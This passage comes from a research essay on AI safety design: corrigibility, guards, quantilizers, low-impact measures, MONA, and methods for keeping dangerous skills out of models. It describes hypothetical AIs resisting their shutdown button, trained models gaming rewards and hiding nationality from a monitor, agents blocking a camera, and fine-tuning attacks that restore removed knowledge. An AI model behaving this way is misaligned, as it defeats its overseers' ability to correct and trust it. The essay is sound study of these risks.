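which is the highest-scoring plan they forgot to forbid, and perhaps a close relative of one they did. Arbital's illustration is a series of attempts to make an AI accept its shutdown button. If the builders make it want the button to exist, it wants nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it wants people not to want it. If they make it want to shut down afterwards, it creates another agent to finish fetching the coffee. These are failed attempts at directing, but the same pressure would act on a limit, because plans that keep the machine running still score higher.

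An allowlist helps because it restricts the search to approved subjects, so a route that the builders forgot stays closed. But an approved subject can still contain a harmful plan. An AI allowed to draw up staff rotas could schedule shifts so that nobody on duty knows how to use the button. It wouldn't need a concept of the button to do this, only a record of which rotas had led to fewer interruptions.

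The limit also has to hold as the system learns. The AIChE defines an inherent safety feature as one so fundamental to a process that nobody can change or defeat it without changing the process. An allowlist inside a system that keeps learning may not meet this definition. It could be more like fire insulation, which may stop working after maintenance. Retraining might give the system a concept that covers an excluded subject in terms its monitors don't recognise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises the same concern about removing abilities from finished models, since hostile users can often restore them.

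A change of setting can undermine past evidence even if the system stays the same. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. A limit that held in a coding assistant would need new tests before anyone relied on it in an assistant that manages staff.

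Limiting may still work, but its chances depend heavily on the subject. Distant alien civilizations are an easy case. The shutdown button is close to the hardest, since it affects every task the system could have. Skill at breaking into servers falls in between, and is much easier to separate from designing alloys than from repairing software.

### Guards as a second line

Limits on capabilities can fail, and nobody can verify that a system has good motives, so builders have strong reason to add guards as well. The AIChE overview reaches the same conclusion about chemical plants. It calls inherent and passive measures the most reliable but considers all four kinds necessary to cover every hazard.

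Arbital agrees that builders should add guards, and advises keeping an AI under development off the internet however safe its design seems. It compares these guards to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they don't plan to let the core melt and rely on the shell to contain it. AI designers should likewise imagine that every guard is missing or has failed, make the design as safe as they can through directing and limiting, and only then add the guards.

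This order is harder to follow when neither directing nor limiting works reliably. A company that uses a coding assistant today has to depend largely on guards. A network restriction will stop many of the assistant's mistakes, and the company can usually recover from those it misses. Arbital's advice that builders never put themselves in the position of having to outwit an AI much more intelligent than people is therefore too strict for the coding assistant. Builders should rely less on guards as a system becomes more capable and its failures become harder to reverse.

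Kroll and colleagues would add that neither a safe model nor a good guard is enough, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. They cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known about the risk, but the organisation had come to treat warning signs as normal.

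Guards on an AI system could encourage the same habit. If a firewall stops an agent from reaching an outside server, the builders may be tempted to record a success and let the agent carry on. According to Arbital, they should be shocked that the agent tried at all and find out which of their assumptions about it was wrong.

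## Bounded tasks and mild optimization

Builders can limit how hard an AI system tries, as well as what it knows, which subjects it thinks about and what it can access. Two copies of a system might have the same knowledge and permissions, but one might stop at the first workable plan while the other spends a month looking for a better one. The second does far more thinking, and spends more of it on unusual plans that nobody has checked.

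### The broom and the cauldron

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an animated broom that floods a workshop after somebody orders it to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. This looks like a modest goal, because extra water can't raise the score above 1. But the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. Say that one broom succeeds with a probability of 99.9%, and that each extra broom it animates as a backup cuts the remaining chance of failure by a factor of ten. With $n$ brooms,

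$$P(\text{full}) = 1 - 10^{-(n+2)}$$

which rises with every broom and never reaches 1. A system that maximizes its expected score therefore always has a reason to make another broom. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point about an AI that has to paint one car pink. If every plan has a slightly better alternative that costs one more unit of energy, the system will use all the energy it can get.

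A bounded task avoids this, because a limited effort can satisfy it completely. The order could be to have the cauldron full at noon with a probability of at least 99%, using one broom and at most an hour of work. A thousand brooms would then do no better than one. If the order left out "at noon", the cauldron would also have to be full next year, so the broom would have a reason to guard it. The broom would again have a reason to add backups if the order didn't accept 99% as enough, because each backup could make a full cauldron slightly more likely.

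A limit on effort also gives the system an acceptable way to fail. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents spent days on their cheat. A time limit could have stopped them sooner, but the surrounding software would have had to enforce it, because the agents might have ignored a limit in their instructions.

### Task-directed AI

The alternative to a task-directed AI is a "sovereign", Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital gives reasons why a task-directed AI might be easier to build safely. It can ask its users questions before and during a task. It needs only as much power as its orders require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing patients may also be easier than describing everything people value. Arbital still rates the problem as "insanely difficult", down from "impossibly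 difficult".

The disadvantage of a task-directed AI is moral hazard. Its users choose what it does for as long as it runs, so they may be tempted to abuse it at any time. With a sovereign, the temptation falls mostly on its developers.

In the comments under the article, Paul Christiano questioned how much safety the human orders add. He described a variant that usually predicts what a person would order and only occasionally asks. He argued that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original design would have failed too, and that most wrong predictions would be harmless. He also thought that constant consultation would put a system at a large disadvantage. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search might find an extreme proposal that people would approve by mistake and that would then kill them, even though the system had predicted their approval correctly.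 If Yudkowsky is right, short orders offer limited protection unless the system also searches less hard for ways to carry them out.

### The 2022 list

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022 in a work of fiction, with a list of design rules posted as "corrigibility at some small length". The characters belong to a civilization that has worked out how to build a limited AI in a hurry but has decided not to build one just in case. Some of its roughly fifteen rules repeat ideas from the Arbital pages, such as working from allowlists and not modelling minds in detail. Others deal mainly with risky operations that the builders can't avoid: operator-looping gives key steps to people, separate questioners check the system's plans, and domaining keeps subjects apart. Five rules are about how much the system attempts and how hard it tries:

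- **Taskishness:** the job has limits in space, time, knowledge and effort.
- **Mild optimization:** the system looks for an adequate solution and stops when it has one.
- **Low impact:** the solution changes little beyond what almost any ordinary way of doing the job would change.
- **Myopia:** as far as possible, the system works on subtasks whose intended effects lie in the near future.
- **Conservatism:** the system prefers ordinary means to strange ones.

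The first two apply to every step inside the system as well as to the whole job. A step may examine ten members of a category but never try to list them all, and it may look for a strategy for five minutes but never keep looking until it finds one. Yudkowsky's reason is that searching very hard tends to lead to an extreme solution. Other qualities of that solution become extreme too, and extreme conditions are more likely to break something. He makes an exception for small formal problems that the builders fully specified in advance, where the system may look for the best answer.

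These rules are advice for designers, and some of them would be dangerous as goals for the system to maximize. The story contains no proofs or experiments, but researchers have studied several of its ideas more formally.

### Why a threshold is not enough

The obvious way to build a mild optimizer is to set a threshold for the probability of success. A system told to paint a car pink, for example, may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Economists call this "satisficing". It allows the system to stop early but doesn't require it to, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, even if it uses up a continent's worth of resources.

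A satisficing system might also replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would very probably paint the car. Arbital calls such a system reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it can approve of its own way of thinking but also of others. Limiting effort doesn't fully solve this, because the system might stay within the limit by building a powerful AI to do the work, as a lazy but clever engineer might.

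Conservatism also narrows the choice by favoring ordinary solutions. In the 2022 list, a system that can solve its problem with an ordinary banana should not use a genetically engineered one. A coding assistant that needs encryption would use a well-known library instead of inventing its own method. But a system shouldn't search for the most ordinary solution possible, because that solution may be odd in other respects. Arbital applies a similar idea to concepts. After seeing some example burritos, the system should learn a simple, narrow concept of a burrito, so that the next thing it makes is likely to be one.

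### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, found a way to quantify this caution. Her 2016 paper proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best few percent of a set of actions its builders already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, and let $U(a)$ be its score. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction $q$, and chooses among those in proportion to $D$. The last action to fit in may get a smaller share. No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

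$$Q_q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be a cost that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \leq \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, even if the builders don't know which actions are costly or why.

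Suppose one of a million equally likely plans is catastrophic. Someone who picks at random has a one in a million chance of disaster. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1% picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, so its chance is at most one in 10,000. If the catastrophic plan has the highest score, a maximizer picks it every time.

A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer. If actions that build a maximizer are very rare in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will very rarely take them, because the same bound applies. Arbital describes this as the key idea in Taylor's proposal.

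#### Repeated steps

The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer acts repeatedly. An independent risk of one in 10,000 per use accumulates, as it did for cross-domain searches, and reaches 63% after 10,000 uses.

The bound weakens much faster if the danger comes from a combination of steps. Suppose three actions are harmless separately but disastrous together, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time, independently. The person then takes all three one time in a million. If each action is also the highest-scoring one at its step, a 1% quantilizer that chooses afresh each time will always take all three. In general, $n$ such choices can multiply the trusted risk by up to $(1/q)^n$, which is a million for $q = 0.01$ and three steps. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

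Builders can avoid the multiplication by having the system choose a whole plan at once, which keeps the chance of disaster in this example at or below one in 10,000. But they would need a trusted distribution over whole plans, and the longer a plan is, the less likely people are to have tried anything like it.

#### The trusted distribution

The quantilizer's safety depends on $D$. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on its programmers' work, and one time in 1,000 a programmer got the tests to pass by switching off the one that failed. If the score counts passing tests, this trick could be among the top 1% of actions, and a quantilizer that samples from that 1% might use it up to 10% of the time.

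Builders would also struggle to confirm a very low catastrophe rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent examples of human behavior without a catastrophe. Those examples might also not apply to an AI. People may have behaved safely because they lacked the access or speed to do anything else.

Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what the score omits. Quantilizers offer the best guarantee if the omitted part of the goal can be extremely bad but only somewhat good, as when a company leaves "don't break the law" out of the score. If the omitted part could be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitating people offers any guarantee.

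Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopper had to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so a maximizer leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Maximizers exploited the flaw in all three games, and quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true goal. Compared with plain imitation of human players, quantilizers did substantially better only in the hopper game, with $q$ at 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where Carey had 380 human games to learn from, so the top 1% was about four games.

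These tests don't show how to apply the method to a large AI model. A comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Low impact

A quantilizer limits unusual actions, whereas a low-impact system tries to limit the effects of its actions. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to avoid listing every harm an AI might cause. They give the system the score

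$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures success at the job, $R$ measures the system's impact on the world, and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts against success. They put an upper limit on $u$ so that no amount of success can justify an enormous impact.

Impact has to be a difference from something, and their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that world a real possibility, the signal that switches on the AI could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ means that the AI came on, one of their proposed measures is

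$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $V_w$ is a long list of facts about a possible world $w$. It might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. With billions of such facts, Armstrong and Levinstein hope, an AI couldn't take over the world without noticeably changing the odds of some of them. Because the measure uses probabilities, it ignores effects that nobody could predict. If the AI's choice of breakfast happens to sway one capricious voter in a very close election, the impact still counts as low.

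The approach has several known problems. A system that tries to minimize change might freeze the world in whatever state counts as unchanged. It might also cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies anyway, an example from Yudkowsky's 2022 list. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline could encourage this, because the patient would have died in a world without the AI.

Nobody knows how to set $\mu$ either. The builders could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it gradually. But one small step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe and useful setting in between. People would talk about almost anything the AI did, and that alone could affect later research and policy.

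Armstrong and Levinstein therefore looked for ways to allow specific large effects. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever the AI answers, so the low-impact requirement doesn't stop it from answering. Together, their answers deflect the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can move around and find out that both are on. A group of low-impact AIs could also unintentionally do great damage together.

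Armstrong and Levinstein let the penalty $R$ in their formula grow without limit, but Yudkowsky argues in his list for a cap. Without one, he says, the system is easy to threaten, even by imagined aliens who might cause enormous changes unless it does as they wish. He also thinks low impact needs mild optimization. A system that keeps working to lower its impact at the twentieth decimal place will probably find any small flaw in the measure, while one that stops at "fairly low" might not.

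Later researchers changed what the penalty measures. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalizes a system for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which more directly discourages it from gaining power.

In the exchange under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky gave a more than 50% chance that a low-impact system with human checks would be much easier to build than a sovereign. Christiano doubted that a system could avoid harm without predicting well what its user would call harmful. The cancer patient example supports his view to some extent, since any person would see immediately that the death defeats the purpose of the cure, but a general measure of change doesn't capture this.

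### Myopia and MONA

Myopia limits how far ahead a system plans. In his list, Yudkowsky suggests dividing a long job into stages and giving each to a separate copy of the system, which doesn't look beyond the end of its stage. The best-tested version of this idea applies to training. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a model so that it never gains from setting up a trick for later.

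Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Normally an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so training can discover plans in which an early step makes a later step pay off. MONA gives an action credit only for its own step. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the two quantities are

$$\underbrace{r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T}_{\text{ordinary training}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}}_{\text{MONA}}$$

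where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward at step $i$, and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the step will help later. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

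In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable description, but an otherwise identical English teacher was described as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

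The third setting was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in to score twice, but the fully myopic agent did not.

MONA fails if the overseer's approval depends on a step's results. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The tone of the summaries began to reflect nationality again, because the fixed copy responded to it. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing its results.

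The method also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers, or remove plans that a model learned elsewhere. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended more monitoring first. The incidents of July 2026 strengthen the case for using it, since OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind them. But the language models in the MONA experiments took only two steps per task, far fewer than the agents in those incidents.

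In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the grid with the camera to test how much MONA depends on its overseer. In the original data, the ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way didn't cheat either, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything also has little chance to cheat, so the result is little evidence of whether a learned overseer would stop a competent agent from cheating.

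### When adequate solutions are rare

Mild optimization depends on a system being able to find an adequate solution without searching very hard. This is possible when the task is to change the colour of a button, but it may not be for the jobs that people most want a powerful AI to do.

The quantilizer makes the problem easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the chance that an action from the trusted distribution does the job, and $r$ the chance that it causes a catastrophe. To be sure of success, the quantilizer has to keep no more than the top fraction $s$ of actions, so the best guarantee it can offer is

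$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \leq \frac{r}{s}$$

With $r$ at one in a million, the bound is one in 100,000 for a job that people manage one time in ten, and one in 1,000 for a job they manage one time in 1,000. For a job they manage one time in a million, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Nobody has come close to carrying out the kind of plan that Yudkowsky's first group of builders needs, so the guarantee is weakest in the emergency for which he wrote the minimality principle.

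This is a serious objection, but $r/s$ is only the worst case, in which all the catastrophic actions score highly. If catastrophes are no more common among successful actions than among the rest, the quantilizer is no more dangerous than the people it learned from, however small $q$ is.

Builders can also divide a hard job into easier stages and have people check the result of each. Without these checks, the risks can multiply, as in the example with three harmless actions. But people can only check what they understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA system would probably never have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

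Another option is to search hard in a narrow field, as a chess engine does, and mildly everywhere else. The 2022 list allows hard search only for small formal problems. If a system has to learn its own model of the world, as it would to design new materials, Yudkowsky would let it look only for adequate answers. A very hard search might find a design that seems to work only because the model is wrong.

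## Leaving capabilities out of trained models

Limits on effort affect how a system uses its skills, but not which skills it has. Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous range of documents, and it learns whatever improves its predictions, rather than a set of skills they chose one by one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an early example in which GPT-2, a model from 2019, picked up some basic French from English documents, some of which contained a few French words.

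Leaving a dangerous skill out of a model is difficult because the relevant passages may be scattered through training documents about other subjects, and part of the skill may come from knowledge the model needs for its job.

### Never learned, removed or refused

A model may give no useful answer about a dangerous virus because it never learned the subject, because its developers tried to remove the knowledge after training (a process called unlearning), or because it has the knowledge but refuses to share it.

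A model that refuses to use a dangerous capability still has it. People can often get past the refusal with a cleverly worded prompt or with fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new text). Fine-tuning is a particular concern for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them.

Successful unlearning would leave a model in the same state as one that never learned the subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's outputs show whether this has happened. They trained a small model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and another model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model seemed, from its outputs, to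 be no longer able to use Korean.

But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster. Its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does, still held much of what it had learned. A model that has been through unlearning can therefore be more like a model that refuses to use a capability than like one that never had it.

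### Making unlearning last

Lee and colleagues also used distillation, training a new model from random parameters to imitate the English-only model. The new model later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It started with no Korean in its parameters, and it could learn little Korean by imitating a model that behaved as if it had none. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

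Distillation also worked when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model. A developer could therefore suppress a dangerous skill with a cheap unlearning method, distill the result into a new model and release only the new one. The drawback is the cost of training a model from scratch. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repair the damage by distillation. The damaged parameters are

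$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to wipe out. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ nothing of it is left. More damage makes the removal last longer but makes the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

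Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters. The method made knowledge related to weapons harder to recover, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. They think the score fell because they repaired the model with very little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data. A developer with more data and computing power might see a smaller drop, but Lee and colleagues haven't shown this.

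Distillation can also pass on damage from the unlearning step. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide while keeping its ability to add and subtract. The model solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems after one unlearning method, but only 62% after another, called RMU. Distilling the RMU model also gave a weaker result.

### Filtering the training data

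Developers can avoid the problem of removal by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported the most thorough public test of this approach among those discussed here. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text about biology that could help somebody make a weapon from some of the training sets. Their filter had up to three steps:

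1. A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which covered about 92% of the main training set.
3. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

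O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. Picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

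O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, whereas people could undo earlier defenses within several hundred steps or fewer. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't a lot. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took around 17 hours on two processors. Somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. The harder part might be finding good training material. The attack's dataset and accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuine weapon instructions would presumably be harder to collect.

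A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Another defense, called circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. But this protection quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. No defense they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning on the dangerous material with a prompt that supplied relevant information.

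Filtering dangerous facts out of training data offers less protection when a model can search the web. If the facts are easy to find, though, a person could look them up without the model, so the model may add little danger. It would add more if the user needed help combining public facts.

### A third less, measured from chance

In the same month, Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what was left. Filtering reduced a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction in performance above chance.

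The percentage sounds more impressive than the experiment was. Suppose that the model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so a drop from 33.7% to 30.8% means that $k$ fell from about 12% to 8%. The unfiltered model knew very little to begin with, and the result doesn't tell us how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a much more capable one. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge or harmless science at this setting, although the results for mathematics were noisy. They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge.

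The same experiment showed how hard it is to recognise dangerous text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step in the filter, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

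### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A filter that removes a whole document because of one bad paragraph also removes the useful paragraphs around it. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology, the subject most closely related to it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using a small classifier to mark each token in the training data as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but didn't learn to predict them. The other version also replaced each marked token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it. They found that filtering tokens removed as much of the models' medical knowledge as filtering documents, with less damage to their knowledge of biology.

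The largest model trained on text with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. When asked medical questions, the token-filtered models often wrote nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

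Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, the model that never saw medical tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Some researchers had worried that a model would need to know a subject to recognise when to refuse it. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn when the model only has to separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted to allow questions about one and block questions about the other would have trouble.

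Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filters miss, or from a few examples in a prompt. Their largest model is too small to settle this. Stricter filters would catch more of those passages, but in Rathi and Radford's tests, models trained with stricter filters also lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

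### Confining a skill to removable parts

Data filtering depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A classifier that flagged fewer documents would discard fewer harmless ones but miss more dangerous ones. Shilov and colleagues instead train the model on all the data and try to keep the unwanted knowledge in a part of the model that they can delete.

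*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the model's prediction. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these changes, depending on the subject of the text. To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues add extra units to the network, steer learning about that subject towards them, and delete them after training. A short round of further training repairs the damage caused by the deletion.

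When training confines what a network learns from labelled examples to one part of the network, related knowledge tends to end up there too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one test, they confined learning about the word "California" to a single position in the network's internal signals, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position without being steered there. Absorption might allow the method to confine what a model learns from dangerous text that a classifier has missed, whereas an ordinary filter would leave that text in the training data.

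Selective gradient masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, the subject was biology and the training data was English Wikipedia. The reserved part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. Training then treats each article according to its label:

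| Article | While the model makes its prediction | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network takes part | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as another subject | The reserved parameters are set to zero | Only the others |
| No confident label | The whole network takes part | All of them |

The rest of the network learns to work without the reserved parameters by training on the articles about other subjects. After training, the developers permanently set those parameters to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

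Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes into the rest of the network by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

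A data filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition. Shilov and colleagues looked at the gradients and found the likely reason their method leaked less. Once the reserved parameters had specialised in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The Wikipedia experiment used a model with 254 million parameters. For a given level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology than a filter that dropped all biology articles. It also did better than a stricter filter that dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science too, and it kept more knowledge of those three subjects. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning after either masking or the stricter filter, compared with 50 after unlearning with RMU. Masking needed about 5–6% more computing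 power to reach the same general knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues tested very small models and measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. The researchers expect the method, like filtering, to be weak when somebody supplies the missing facts in a prompt. But it has an advantage for a company that needs a dangerous skill only occasionally, because one training run produces a version with the skill and, after the deletion, one without it.

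*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many smaller networks called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge in a trained model into designated experts that developers can remove. Only those experts learn from the hazardous text. Ordinary tokens aren't sent to them, so the other experts learn to process ordinary text without them, and the hazardous knowledge already in the other experts should fade. The parts of the model that all tokens share stay frozen, so hazardous knowledge stored there could survive the removal.

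### Showing that a skill is absent

Elicitation means trying hard to bring out an ability that a model may have. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool or further training. Let $S(e)$ be the model's score under elicitation method $e$, $T$ the set of methods that the testers tried, and $E$ the set of all methods that somebody might use. Then

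$$\max_{e \in T} S(e) \leq \max_{e \in E} S(e)$$

so testers who try more methods can raise their estimate of the model's ability, but they can't be sure they have found its limit. O'Brien and colleagues make the same concession about their own attacks. Lee and colleagues ran several fine-tuning attacks with different settings and judged each model by the most successful one, which is a sensible rule for anyone who claims that a skill is gone.

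The bilingual model shows why fine-tuning is a better test than questions alone. It behaved almost exactly like a model that had never learned Korean, so even very careful questions would have missed the difference, which showed up in how quickly the model relearned Korean. If a model takes as long to learn a skill as a similar model that never had it, the skill was probably absent. But this comparison requires training a second model without the skill, which would be very expensive for a developer of the largest models.

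Scores can also rise when a model has no dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that an attack on the filtered models' internal signals improved their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the harder version. They suspect the attack led the models to use tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A tester who relied on the easier version might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

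Even a skill that really is absent from a model can reappear in the system around it. When given just a paper's summary, the filtered biology models could answer questions they otherwise couldn't. A more capable model might work out a missing fact from related knowledge, or search for it. Testers therefore need to give the model the tools and documents it will have in use. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that the model doesn't know something that customers can find by turning on web search in the same product.

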